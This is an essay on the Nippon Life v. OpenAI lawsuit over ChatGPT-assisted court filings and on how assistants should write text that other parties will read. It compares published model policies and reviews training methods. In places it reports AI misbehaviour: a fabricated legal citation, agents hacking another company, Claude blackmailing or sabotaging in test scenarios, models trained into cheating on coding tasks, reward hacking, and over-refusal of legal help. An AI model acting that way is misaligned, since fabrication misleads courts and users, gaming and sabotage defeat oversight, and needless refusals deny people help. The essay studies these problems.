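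By then, or soon after, she had filed 21 more motions, a subpoena and eight notices. She had also started a second lawsuit, against two other companies, and she added Nippon to it in March 2025. Nippon counts 44 motions and similar papers in that case, plus 14 requests for the court to accept a fact without proof. When Nippon's lawyer asked for more time after an accident, she asked the court to make him prove his injuries.

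One of Dela Torre's filings cited *Carr v. Gateway* with a reference number that leads to unrelated rulings on overtime pay and job discrimination. Nippon asked ChatGPT whether it knew the case, and ChatGPT summarized it and gave the same false reference. This is fairly good evidence that the citation came from ChatGPT, provided Nippon's question did not include the number. Nippon also points to the style of her filings and to a scales-of-justice icon that also appears in ChatGPT's answers. Dela Torre has not hidden her use of ChatGPT, which she described to the court as a tool for people without lawyers.

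Nippon makes three claims against OpenAI:

- **Interference with a contract.** OpenAI, through ChatGPT, knowingly induced Dela Torre to break the settlement.
- **Abuse of process.** She used court procedures to punish Nippon, and OpenAI helped her.
- **Unlicensed practice of law.** ChatGPT gave her legal advice and drafted court papers without a licence.

It wants $300,000 for its costs and $10 million in punitive damages. It also wants court orders to stop OpenAI from helping Dela Torre with legal matters and from practising law in Illinois.

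### Can OpenAI have known or intended this?

In May 2026 OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the lawsuit would fail even if everything it alleged were true. RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit* reports that OpenAI told the court ChatGPT does not have or use "any degree of legal knowledge or skill". OpenAI argued that Dela Torre was entitled to represent herself and to use ChatGPT to do it, and that it was up to the judge in her own cases to decide whether her arguments were appropriate. It also argued that a system that predicts text can't have the knowledge or intent that the interference and abuse claims require.

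*When the Chatbot Reopens a Closed File*, by Houston Harbaugh, a law firm that represents insurers, also lists several objections from OpenAI that have little to do with AI. OpenAI argues that Illinois does not allow interference claims based on what someone did in an earlier lawsuit, and that asking a court to set aside a settlement does not breach it. It also argues that abuse of process requires the misuse of a power such as arrest or seizure, so filing many motions is not enough, and that only licensed lawyers can sue over unlicensed practice, which rules out Nippon. If the judge accepts these points, the case could end without a ruling on whether a developer is responsible for a chatbot's legal advice.

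Nippon replied in July that the defendant is OpenAI, not ChatGPT, and that a manufacturer is responsible for its tool. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) describes two further arguments: that OpenAI showed its intent in how it trained the model, and that it knew about Dela Torre's chats because it monitors conversations.

The argument about monitoring seems weak, because a conversation can pass through an automated filter without anyone at OpenAI learning that a particular settlement exists. The argument about training is stronger, since approval-based training does encourage models to agree with their users. But training a model to please people is very different from intending one of them to break a particular contract. The dates in the complaint also weaken Nippon's case, because Dela Torre told her lawyer that she wanted to challenge the settlement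 before she showed ChatGPT his reply. ChatGPT may still have been decisive by persuading her to ignore good advice.

Nippon's claims are also in tension with each other. To prove abuse of process, it describes Dela Torre as set on revenge, but its interference claim requires that a chatbot misled her. Dela Torre, who is not a party to the case, raised this objection in a notice filed in July. Nippon further argues that someone with her reported hand and elbow problems could not have filed so much without ChatGPT, which is awkward because Nippon stopped her disability payments.

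Kalish accuses OpenAI of contradicting itself by praising ChatGPT as a tool that advances access to justice while also describing it as a mere predictor of words. Those positions can be reconciled, since a book of legal forms can also be useful without having any intentions. OpenAI's denial that ChatGPT uses any legal skill is harder to accept, because the model has passed a bar exam.

In August Nippon asked to submit new material on this point, about OpenAI's AI agents hacking into another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI had described the agents as "hyperfocused" on a goal. This makes it harder to argue that no language model can pursue a goal, but it proves nothing about what ChatGPT was doing when it answered Dela Torre or what OpenAI knew.

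In July the court put OpenAI's request on hold while it considered whether to join the case to Dela Torre's own lawsuits. The case was still pending on 9 October 2026, and the court appears not to have ruled on the request by early December.

### Laws against practising without a licence

American states did not always restrict legal work to lawyers. In 1842, Kalish notes, New Hampshire gave every citizen over 21 the right to practise law. Illinois was stricter, and in 1841 its Supreme Court refused to accept a document signed by a litigant's unlicensed agent, saying that the licensing law protected people from "the mistakes, the ignorance, and unskillfulness of pretenders". In 1917, when lawyers faced competition from companies offering legal services, Illinois passed a second law that bans corporations from offering them. These laws therefore protect both the public and lawyers' business.

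People who represent themselves don't need a licence, because the licensing laws are meant to protect people from incompetent representatives. Self-represented litigants may lose through ignorance, but the case is their own, and requiring a licence would keep anyone who couldn't afford a lawyer out of court. The exemption doesn't cover helpers. Kalish thinks an unlicensed friend who had given Dela Torre the same help would plainly have broken the law.

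These laws fit chatbots badly, partly because of their wording. Curtis-Ives (2026) points out in *ChatGPT on trial* that the Illinois statute Nippon relies on forbids a "person" to practise without a licence, and that ChatGPT is not a person. The 1917 law seems the more natural choice because OpenAI is a corporation, but Nippon did not use it.

The law also distinguishes legal information, which anyone may give, from legal advice. A library book about settlements gives every reader the same information, while a lawyer applies the law to one client's facts. Pierga (2026) argues in *GPT, Esquire* that this distinction blurs when software responds to the details a user types in. In her view, ChatGPT assessed Dela Torre's situation and helped draft her papers, which would probably have been unlicensed practice if a human had done it. Illinois courts define the practice of law to include "all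 advice to clients" on legal matters. Read literally, that could cover a chatbot's answer to a tenant who asks whether her notice is valid.

A licence also carries duties that make sense only for people. A lawyer who gives bad advice can be sued for malpractice or lose the right to practise. No bar association could discipline ChatGPT, and a court that found it had practised law without a licence could not require it to get one. The likely remedy is an order to stop, which Nippon asks for.

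Finally, licensing laws exist mainly to protect the person who receives the advice, but here that person's opponent is suing. Nippon cites an Illinois case about a website that generated personalized demand letters for people to send to insurers. The case helps show that software can raise licensing problems, but the plaintiff was a law firm, so it doesn't answer OpenAI's objection that only lawyers can sue.

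### A New York bill and OpenAI's own policy

When Nippon sued OpenAI, New York legislators were advancing a bill to bar chatbots from posing as licensed professionals and to let affected users sue, according to *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT*. It is unclear how far the bill has progressed since then. The bill is separate from the New York law on chatbots and children that LaCasse reported in October 2026 in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*.

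The argument for such a bill is that a chatbot that falsely claims to be a lawyer benefits nobody and may mislead a worried tenant. The bill would also give a remedy to people who relied on the advice. But its effect would depend on what counts as posing as a lawyer. If it means claiming to hold a licence, developers can comply easily, but the ban would not cover cases like Dela Torre's, because Nippon does not allege that ChatGPT told her it was a lawyer. If it means giving the kind of advice a lawyer gives, developers who fear lawsuits would have good reason to refuse all legal questions. Under either definition, users' right to sue would not help a landlord or insurer who has to answer the filings.

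OpenAI's usage policies allow people to get legal or medical advice from ChatGPT only if a licensed professional takes part, according to ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license*. Nippon says OpenAI introduced this restriction on 29 October 2025, nine months after Dela Torre began filing.

The policy is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's argument that she was entitled to use ChatGPT to represent herself, since a person with no lawyer usually has no licensed professional involved. It also restricts what users may do without necessarily changing what the model will answer. ChatGPT still answered the imaginary tenant's question in the Australian test of free assistants, published in 2026. A policy that users don't read and the model doesn't apply mostly helps the company blame the user when something goes wrong.

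Nippon treats the change as evidence that OpenAI knew people were using ChatGPT for legal help and waited too long to act. Courts should be careful with that argument. If they treat tightening a policy as an admission of fault, developers will hesitate to do it. For this reason, the federal rules of evidence generally prevent parties from using later safety measures to prove fault, although they allow such evidence for some other purposes.

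### What each rule would encourage

Making users responsible for what they file gives them a reason to check at least the facts they know. Only Dela Torre knew what had happened when she signed the settlement, and only she decided to file. But a penalty can't give someone the ability to spot a bad legal argument, and a large one may scare people with good claims away from court. A large penalty may also be impossible to collect. Dela Torre told the court she was in financial hardship, so she probably could not have paid Nippon's $300,000.

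Holding users liable also does little to make the answers more accurate. OpenAI loses nothing directly when a user pays a fine, and most users can't tell which assistant is more accurate, so they can't switch to it.

A lawyer who signs a filing is much better placed to prevent errors, because lawyers have training, databases and a licence to lose, and they must check what they sign. Their liability gives them a reason to turn down hopeless cases and to buy tools that link every claim to its source, which rewards the companies that build those tools. Dela Torre's lawyer gave her the right answer, but his liability could not stop her from dismissing him. Most false citations come from people who have no lawyer.

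The developer can improve the answers for everybody at once, so making it pay for errors looks attractive, but the effect depends on the liability rule. Suppose an assistant answers one question from each of 1,000 tenants, using invented numbers. A correct answer is worth £200 to a tenant and a wrong one costs them £1,000. The developer earns £5 per answer, or £5,000 in total. Without further checks, 50 answers are wrong, and checks costing £3,000 would cut that to 20.

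| Rule | The developer's most profitable choice | Developer's profit | Tenants' overall gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer never pays | Answer without checks | £5,000 | £140,000 |
| Developer pays for every wrong answer | Refuse to answer | £0 | £0 |
| Developer pays only if it skipped the checks | Answer with checks | £2,000 | £176,000 |

Under the second rule, even the careful developer would owe £20,000 for the remaining errors and lose £18,000 overall. It refuses to answer because it would bear the full cost of wrong answers but receive only a small part of the benefit of right ones. It could instead charge at least £23 an answer, which many tenants would find worth paying. But free assistants would disappear, and the people who most need them are the least able to pay.

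The third rule works best here, but only under the example's assumption that a court can decide which checks are reasonable. That seems manageable for fabricated citations, because a developer can have its software look up each case before showing it, and a court can find out whether it did.

Eran Kahana, in Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross*, also treats the dispute as a product design problem. Nippon's complaint does not include a product liability claim, but Nippon's July reply draws on product liability law. A federal court in Florida has held that a chatbot may count as a product, according to George Mason University (2026), but that case concerned a teenager's death. American product liability law usually covers injury and property damage, so legal fees like Nippon's may fall outside it.

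Kahana wants AI systems to give legal information but refuse to practice law, and criticizes OpenAI for building one without such refusals. Such refusals would have stopped ChatGPT from drafting Dela Torre's motions. An assistant designed this way could still explain notice periods in New South Wales, but presumably couldn't tell the Australian tenant what she needed to know, that her 41 days' notice was too short. The order that Nippon wants could deny the same help to everyone in Illinois, including people whose insurers have wrongly refused to pay.

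Who can sue also affects how developers behave. A developer that has to compensate its own users for careless answers has a reason to tell them when a claim is weak. If it also has to compensate their opponents, it has a reason to avoid helping anyone in a dispute, however strong their case. Courts generally don't let people sue the other side's lawyer for arguing against them. Judges penalize bad filings instead, and it would be strange to give an insurer more protection against a chatbot than against a law firm. This problem did not arise in *Moffatt*, where a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada to its own chatbot's answer, because the person misled was the airline's own customer.

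A duty of reasonable care would be hardest to apply to the reply that started the Nippon dispute, because it allegedly contained no false citation that software could look up. A court would have to decide what a careful answer to Dela Torre's question would have been. It might have been that a letter can feel dismissive and still be right about the law, and that another lawyer could tell her whether this letter was right.

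## How should a model behave when others will read its answer?

OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a long document on how they want their models to behave. A court deciding what a careful answer to Dela Torre would have been might well look at both. Anthropic released a new version of its document, which it calls a constitution, in January 2026, and OpenAI rewrote its own, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. Both documents describe aims rather than results, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, according to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026).

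### What the two companies ask for

Anthropic wants Claude to be more honest than most people are. *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, by the blogger Mowshowitz, quotes a passage that rules out even white lies, such as telling someone you love a gift you dislike. Claude should admit when it is unsure or doesn't know, and should sound neither more nor less confident than it is. It is also dishonest to placate someone with a deliberately vague answer, such as telling a tenant with a weak claim that "it depends."

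Claude may still choose what to emphasize. In Anthropic's example, someone whose pet died of a preventable illness asks whether they could have done something differently. Claude can point out that things look clearer in hindsight, rather than claim that nothing would have helped. Similarly, Claude can put the tenant's best point first in a letter.

Anthropic wants Claude to avoid harming third parties, writing deceptive text, or helping people deceive others. Claude should generally treat harm it causes directly as worse than harm that someone else chooses to cause with its help. The harm from a misleading letter falls somewhere between the two, because Claude writes the letter but a tenant asks for it and sends it.

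OpenAI built the new Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimizing harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Honesty includes the model being truthful about its uncertainty, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected and following professional norms. Those people presumably include a landlord who receives a letter.

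Under the Spec, the model should also approach questions objectively unless the user or developer explicitly asks for a particular perspective, and it should not infer such a request from what it thinks the user wants to hear. This default suits disputes. A tenant asks for a perspective when she requests the strongest possible letter, but not when she angrily asks whether her landlord can do this. If she asks for the letter and then asks whether she has a good case, the model should presumably go back to being objective.

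OpenAI wants the model to point out consequences that the user may have overlooked, but to leave the decision to the user. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the Spec's example of a user who might later regret sending an angry email. The model can help the user reconsider, but must not treat its guess about what they will later want as their decision. Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and so teach the model little about difficult cases. A truthful but one-sided letter to a landlord would be a harder example.

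OpenAI has been more cautious than Anthropic about regulated advice, such as legal advice. Its February 2025 Spec told models to provide information without giving such advice (Mowshowitz, *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*). In August 2026 OpenAI added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises (OpenAI, *Model Release Notes*, 2026). Anthropic's list of seven things Claude must never do, such as helping to build weapons of mass destruction, does not include giving legal advice. Anthropic also tells Claude never to treat an unhelpful answer as automatically safe.

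### When the reader takes an argument for a finding

The constitution's honesty rules apply to sincere assertions, which are statements Claude itself claims are true. They don't cover performative writing, which both Claude and its user understand is not Claude's own view. If a tenant asks for a persuasive letter, Claude isn't lying when it argues only her side. Mowshowitz's own code of honesty has a similar exception for the board game Diplomacy, where the players have agreed that they may lie. But a landlord who receives the tenant's letter hasn't agreed to anything similar.

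The same difficulty arises when Claude explains what a tarot card means. The constitution allows it to do this without discussing whether tarot works, because the context makes the assumption clear. But if the user copies the answer and sends it to someone else, that person doesn't see the context.

A landlord who gets a letter signed by his tenant knows it gives her side. If she sends him the same paragraphs under the heading "ChatGPT's assessment of our dispute", he may think the assistant considered both sides and found against him.

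Some texts mislead even when the right person has signed them, because the reader expects the signer's own words or memories. The victim's statement in *R v Gibson* and the immigration agent's use-of-force report both had this problem.

A workable rule has two parts. If an outside reader would take a text for the model's own judgment, the model should hold it to the standard of a sincere assertion. If the user will sign the text, it should contain only facts the user has supplied or the model has checked. The second part matters because models fill gaps in a letter with what similar letters usually contain, such as "I have raised this with you several times". A tenant who raised the problem only once may sign that without noticing the error. It would be better for the model to leave a blank for her to fill in. The rule is an inference, but it follows fairly directly from Anthropic's wish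 that Claude not write deceptive text.

Users could solve part of the problem themselves. Mowshowitz thinks people who share a model's output should name the model and ideally include the prompt. But a tenant might prefer to leave out her prompt, because it would show her landlord that she had asked the model to argue her side.

### Four positions

Suppose a landlord wants to keep £600 of a tenant's deposit to replace a stained carpet, and she asks an assistant for help. People disagree about what kind of helper the assistant should be.

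An honest advocate would take the tenant's side and make the best case the facts allow. Landlords and their agents write about deposits all the time, while she may do it once in her life. Courts and dispute schemes expect each side to argue for itself, which works badly if only one side can. The landlord will get to reply. If the model put his case in her letter, it would be doing his work and making her decision about what to concede.

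Others would want the model to give the same assessment whoever asks. A tenant and landlord may be using the same assistant, and flattering both can leave both worse off. Suppose an adjudicator would probably let the landlord keep £240 of the tenant's deposit, and arguing the case would take each of them £50 worth of time. If the assistant tells them both this, the landlord should accept anything above £190 and the tenant should pay anything up to £290, so they have room to settle. But if it tells the landlord to expect £450 and tells the tenant to expect to lose only £60, the landlord will hold out for at least £400 and the tenant will offer at most £110. They then can't settle, and each spends £50 worth of time arguing the case.

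Experienced users can also get answers tailored to them. Mowshowitz reported that Claude considered one theory of rational decision-making obviously correct. Readers pointed out that Claude hedged more in other contexts, and he concluded that his identity and stored memories had probably influenced the reply.

A landlord and a tenant will rarely describe a carpet in the same way, so an even-handed model can properly reach different conclusions from their different accounts. It can narrow the gap by giving both a conditional answer, such as how much of the deposit the landlord could keep if the carpet was nearly new and how much if it was old.

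A third view is that the model should write so that any reader can check the answer. Then nobody has to trust the model, and the model doesn't have to guess what the user will do with the text. If the answer links to the deposit scheme's guidance, the tenant can check it before she sends anything, and the landlord can open it in seconds. The tribunal member in the Geismayrs' case had to search for ten rulings that came without citations. But the landlord can't check for what the answer leaves out unless he already knows about it, and a link can't show what condition the carpet was in three years ago.

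Finally, the model could decline and refer her to a professional. A model's wrong answers sound as confident as its right ones, and a tenant facing eviction on Friday may have no time to recover from a wrong one. A housing adviser can read the tenancy agreement, notice what the tenant hasn't mentioned and telephone the landlord. If the adviser is a lawyer, the tenant can also complain to a regulator or sue over bad advice. But a lawyer would probably cost more than the £600 in dispute over the carpet. In its October 2025 Spec, OpenAI (2025) told its models never to refuse a request unless its rules required it.

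The positions conflict less than they seem to, because the tenant needs both a letter to her landlord and a private assessment of her case. The letter can argue her side, but the assessment should be the same one the landlord would get if he supplied the same facts. Both should be easy to check. A referral works best alongside an answer, particularly if it names a free service that handles this kind of dispute.

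If a tenant wants to send the model's assessment to her landlord, the model should keep it even-handed, because he would be reading it as an assessment. Something more partisan might help her more, so if she wants to persuade him, the model can offer to write a letter in her name.

### What lawyers owe to courts and opponents

Lawyers also write to other people on a client's behalf, and their rules set different duties to the client and to those readers. The American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which US states have adopted in varying forms, require a lawyer to give the client candid advice. In a letter to an opponent, the lawyer must not knowingly make a false statement about an important fact or the law, and a misleading half-truth can count as a false statement. But the lawyer generally doesn't have to volunteer facts that hurt the client.

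Lawyers must disclose more to courts. If the opponent has missed a binding ruling that goes directly against the client, the lawyer must disclose it. A lawyer who learns that important evidence they offered was false must correct it, if necessary by telling the court. When the other side is absent, as in some urgent applications, the lawyer must tell the judge every important fact they know, including the unfavourable ones.

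That duty to speak for an absent opponent is a useful guide for models. A landlord can answer his tenant's letter, but Maccabi's fans were not represented in the group that read the West Midlands Police paper. A model drafting a paper for such a group should look much harder for evidence that supports the absent side and include it.

The Model Rules forbid a lawyer acting for a client from suggesting that they are disinterested when dealing with someone who has no lawyer. A tenant in a dispute over her deposit gives a similar impression when she sends her landlord a printout titled "independent AI analysis". The assistant has no stake in the deposit, but it worked from her account and at her request.

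The comparison with lawyers is limited because most of these duties depend on what the lawyer knows, and a model that has heard only one side's story often knows very little. It is therefore not enough for the model to avoid statements it knows are false. Its first version also has to be right, because it may never hear of the dispute again, whereas a lawyer can correct a letter the following week.

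Lawyers have a duty to disclose adverse rulings, but a tenant who represents herself does not. If a model finds such a ruling while drafting for her, it should tell her and suggest how to respond to it. She may be allowed to leave the ruling out, but the tribunal could find it anyway, and she would then have no reply ready. Even if she leaves it out, the model should not write that no court has ruled against her position.

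### Six behaviours

These sources support six behaviours. Only parts of them are stated outright, so the table separates those parts from what is inferred.

| Behaviour | Stated in a source | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Notice signs that others will read the text | OpenAI wants models to use context to work out what the user intends | The likely reader is part of that context |
| Separate the user's account from established facts | Anthropic and OpenAI want models to be honest about uncertainty | The text should show which facts came from the user |
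| Cite only sources that the assistant has opened, with a link | The High Court in *Ayinde* told lawyers to check AI research against authoritative sources | The assistant should check before it cites |
| Keep essential caveats in the text that the user will pass on | Anthropic doesn't want Claude to write deceptive text | A true statement can deceive once its caveat is gone |
| Tell the user the other side's strongest reply | OpenAI wants models to point out overlooked consequences | The opponent's reply is often one of them |
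| Refuse to certify facts or pose as an independent expert | The Model Rules forbid lawyers to appear disinterested when they are not | The same should apply to an assistant helping one side |

Users often reveal that someone else will read the text. They paste in a landlord's email and ask for a reply, ask for a "statement" or a "report", or ask the assistant to confirm something "so I can show him". ChatGPT itself had urged Allan Brooks to write to security agencies, so the conversation already showed that others might read its text.

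A model can usually separate the user's account from established facts in a few words. "Your landlord broke the agreement" may be false if the tenant has left something out, but "If he received your messages and did nothing, he probably broke the agreement" stays accurate whoever reads it. The conditional wording also shows the tenant what she has to prove.

An assistant that can't search should describe the rule in general terms and tell the user where to look it up, instead of citing it from memory. An assistant that can search should read the text around the passage it relies on, in case that text changes the answer. It should link to the passage itself, because a link to the front page of a government website leaves most of the checking to the reader.

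A caveat is essential if removing it would change what a sensible reader concludes. The warning at the bottom of ChatGPT's website did not reach Judge Castel, because Schwartz copied only the cases. A condition is harder to lose if it is in the same sentence as the conclusion. A user can still cut it out, but only by deliberately changing the meaning.

An assistant can decline to certify a fact and still help with it. If a tenant uploads a photograph and asks the assistant to confirm that a mark on her carpet is ordinary wear, it can describe the mark and explain how people usually tell wear from damage. It can't confirm when the mark appeared, or even that the photograph shows her carpet. If she asks for an expert report, it can instead offer a summary of her evidence under her own name and a list of questions for whoever prepared the inventory.

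OpenAI's October 2025 Spec also told models to consider the likely goals of third parties when interpreting an instruction, but not to act as enforcers of law or morality. An assistant that suspects the tenant of hiding something should ask her about it rather than contact the landlord.

### A deposit deduction

The tenant in the carpet dispute lived in her flat in England for three years. She spilled coffee on the bedroom carpet and could not get the stain out. She remembers the letting agent telling her, when she moved in, that the carpet was about five years old. She tells the assistant all this and asks for something she can send to prove that the landlord can't charge her £600, the price of a new carpet.

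A poor answer might read:

> I have reviewed the evidence, and your landlord's deduction is unlawful. Carpets have a legal lifespan of five years, after which a landlord cannot charge for damage. You are entitled to your full deposit and up to three times its value in compensation.

Every sentence in the answer is wrong. The assistant has seen no evidence apart from her message. English law sets no lifespan for carpets. A court can order a landlord to pay one to three times the deposit for breaking the rules on protecting deposits, but not for claiming too much from one. The answer also leaves out the coffee. If she sends it, the landlord can reply with a photograph of the stain, and he will have good reason to doubt whatever she writes next.

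A better assistant would start with an assessment for her alone:

> You will probably have to pay something for the stain, but probably not the full price of a new carpet. The amount depends mostly on the carpet's age. If it would normally last ten years and was eight years old when you left, your share of the £600 is about £120. If it was new when you moved in, your share is about £420. Your landlord's best reply is that your only evidence that it was old is the agent's remark. Does the inventory or an email give its age? If you and he can't agree, the scheme that protects your deposit has a free dispute service. Its deadline is worth checking.

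Under this calculation, she pays for the part of the carpet's life that the stain used up. An eight-year-old carpet with a ten-year life has two years left, so her share is £600 × 2/10, or £120. The ten-year life is an assumption, and an adjudicator might choose another figure. With a twelve-year life, her share would be £600 × 4/12, or £200. A real answer should also link to the scheme's guidance on old carpets, which the assistant should open first.

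The assessment is useful even if she can't answer the question about the inventory. She now knows that £600 is probably too much, that she will probably have to pay something, and that a document showing the carpet's age could save her £300.

Suppose she looks and finds nothing in writing. The assistant could then draft this letter for her to sign:

> You have asked me to pay £600 for a new bedroom carpet. I am willing to pay for the stain, but not to replace an old carpet with a new one. The letting agent told me when I moved in that the carpet was about five years old, so it was about eight years old when I left. If a carpet like this lasts ten years, my share of the £600 is £120. If you have a receipt showing that the carpet was newer, please send me a copy and I will work out the figure again. Otherwise, please agree by 14 June to return the other £480. If we can't agree, I will ask the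 deposit scheme to decide.

This is an advocate's letter, so it leaves out the £420 figure and doesn't point out that the agent's remark is her only evidence. But the landlord can see where the carpet's age comes from, what the calculation assumes and which document would prove her wrong. None of this depends on an assistant's authority, so the letter needn't mention an assistant unless the scheme's rules require it.

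Before the tenant sends the letter, the assistant should warn her that it accepts responsibility for the stain and that the landlord can show it to the adjudicator. She could concede nothing and make him prove the damage, as long as she doesn't deny the spill. Offering £120 seems wiser, because he probably has photographs, but she is entitled to decide otherwise. If she asks the assistant to write that the stain was there when she moved in, it should refuse to write that but still help with the rest of the letter.

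### Do caveats weaken a good letter?

A deserving tenant might object that caveats will make her letter look weak beside the landlord's, which will have none. She would be right about many of the caveats that assistants add. A line about consulting a qualified professional gives the landlord no information about the carpet, and a letter full of "may" and "possibly" makes her seem to doubt her own case. The model should leave such caveats out and let her be blunt about what she knows first-hand, such as the date she returned the keys.

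The condition about the carpet's age helps the tenant more than it hurts her. Without it, a landlord with a receipt can show that her figure is wrong and suggest that she made it up. If her letter states the condition, she can correct the figure from the receipt without discrediting the rest of it.

Honesty will still cost some users money. A landlord who knows little law might have returned the whole £600 after reading the poor answer's threat of triple compensation, and the tenant loses that chance if the model refuses to write the threat. But she would have got the money by frightening him with a false statement, which a lawyer would not have been allowed to make for her either. The model's refusal to write false threats also protects her when the landlord asks it for a letter.

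### The model cannot know who will read it

Many answers are read by someone the user didn't have in mind when asking. A tenant may ask a question out of curiosity in March and forward the reply in June. The model can't predict this, and questioning every user about their plans would be tiresome. OpenAI's October 2025 Spec told models to assume good intentions and avoid unnecessary questions.

The model doesn't need to predict whether anyone else will read its answer, because most of the six behaviours help the user either way. Putting a condition in the right sentence or linking to the right paragraph adds only a few words, and it gives the tenant a better answer even if she never forwards it. Who the reader is matters only for a few choices, such as whose name goes on the text or how much of the other side's case to include. The model can ask about those when they come up.

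This works less well for texts that are safe in one setting and misleading in another. A student might want a mock expert report on a damp wall for a class, and a tenant might want the same report for a tribunal. The model could write it for either, with an invented expert's name and a heading that marks it as an exercise. No wording can stop the tenant from deleting the heading, but she would then be forging a report, and the prompts in her account could show it.

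### Too much caution

The strongest objection is that careful models will fail the people who most need them. Someone without a lawyer may not understand a conditional answer, may be too upset to answer questions, and may have no other source of help if the assistant refuses. More people now bring claims without lawyers, and the mix of outcomes has not clearly worsened, so turning them away could do more harm than the errors it would prevent.

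A model should judge caution by how it affects the user. It should refer a tenant in a deposit dispute over a carpet to the deposit scheme, which would decide the dispute for free, because referring her to a solicitor would bring her no closer to a decision. It should give her a provisional answer and then ask one question, since she may give up after the second question if it asks five before answering. The answer should be in the first sentence, where a tired person will find it.

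Some situations call for a prompt referral, such as a court date tomorrow, a possible arrest or the loss of a home. Even then, the model can first identify the deadline, list the documents to bring and draft a short request for more time, using only what the user has told it. If no adviser is available before the hearing, that request may be the only document the judge gets from the user.

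## How could this behaviour be trained?

OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents describe how their models should behave, but the companies still have to train the models to behave that way. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that different behaviours often need different techniques. For example, a program can check whether a link opens, but not whether a tenant's letter treats her landlord fairly.

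Most of the methods below use reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a prompt, a grader scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The grader can be a person, a program or another model. The main danger is reward hacking, in which the model raises its score without doing what the developer wanted.

Researchers have tested parts of what an assistant would need in a dispute, mostly on small models and on questions with known answers. Apparently nobody has published an experiment that trains a model to write text for the other party to read.

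### Training on the written rules

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) says that Anthropic's constitution plays "a crucial role" in training. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) explains part of the process. A model writes documents about the constitution and stories about AI systems that live up to it, and Anthropic trains Claude on them much as it would on any other text. Claude then learns from sample conversations and, finally, from reinforcement learning.

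Kutasov and colleagues tested Claude in invented scenarios where it could blackmail someone or sabotage research. Training on conversations in which the assistant behaved well cut the rate of bad behaviour from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the conversations also explained its values, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which users asked for advice on an ethical dilemma, worked as well. Claude had rewritten each reply in that set using the relevant part of the constitution, and without this step the rate was 19%.

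A developer could build a similar training set from disputes. Users would ask for letters and assessments, and the replies would explain, for instance, why the assistant won't call its own answer an independent report. The model would learn by imitating these replies, so they need to be good, but they don't need scores. This method has not been tested for this purpose. Kutasov and colleagues warn that a model may memorize a constitution without adopting its values.

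Later training can undo what a model has learned. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained a model on rules that included never gaming an evaluation. They then rewarded it for cheating on coding tasks, and it learned to cheat. A model that has learned to be fair to landlords might similarly become less fair if its developer later rewards it for pleasing tenants.

### Rewarding "I don't know"

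Telling a model to admit uncertainty helps only a little. Chen, Yin and Zhou (2026) found in *LegalCiteBench* that such instructions reduced some confident inventions but did not make the models' legal citations more accurate.

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) built the incentive into training instead. Their model received 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error. Under Kalai and colleagues' scoring rule, that penalty corresponds to answering only when more than 50% confident. The method needs questions with known answers and a grader that can tell an error from an abstention.

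The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, on factual questions with retrieved documents provided. The trained versions differed only in the reward for abstaining.

| Reward for abstaining | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| −1 (same as an error) | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| −0.5 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
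| +0.5 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising the reward from −1 to 0 reduced wrong answers by 20 points and correct answers by less than 4. Raising it again to 0.5 reduced wrong answers by less than 4 more points and correct answers by another 6.

Training a model to abstain can make it decline questions it could previously answer. Wei and colleagues also tried an older method, which relabels every question the model can't answer with "I don't know" and trains the model on those labels. That model declined to answer 91.3% of the problems on a school mathematics test, and its accuracy fell from 83% to 2.4%. The model trained with the three-way reward got 84.6% right on the same test.

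A 50% confidence threshold is too low when a tenant is deciding whether to ignore an eviction notice. A fixed penalty gives the model a single threshold, and some researchers have trained a separate model for each threshold. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) presents a way to vary the threshold within one model. An assistant trained that way could be stricter about deadlines than about how long a carpet usually lasts.

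A developer can also reward accurate statements of confidence. Suppose the model gives an answer with confidence *c* and loses (*c* − *y*)² points, where *y* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. It loses least on average when *c* equals *p*, its chance of being right. But it also loses nothing if it gives an answer it knows to be wrong and states a confidence of zero. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) notes that training on such a score alone may reduce accuracy. One fix is to add a point for every correct answer. The expected score when *c* equals *p* is then *p* − *p*(1 − *p*), or *p*², so the model always does better by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

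*CalibraRL* (2026) treats confident errors and needless abstentions as separate faults. Its reward for abstaining depends on how often the model gets the same question right when it does answer, which should discourage the model from abstaining when it could answer correctly.

These methods suit questions such as how many days' notice a landlord must give. They have not been tested on letters, which contain many claims, or on questions such as what share of a carpet's price is fair. A grader would have to score each claim in a letter separately, and some claims have no answer key.

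### Rewarding citations that a program can open

*DR Tulu* (2025), a project that trains models to write research reports, uses a reward with two parts. A program checks what share of the references lead to a stored document, and another model rates whether the cited text supports each claim. The developer needs a collection of sources but doesn't need a set of correct answers, so training data are fairly cheap.

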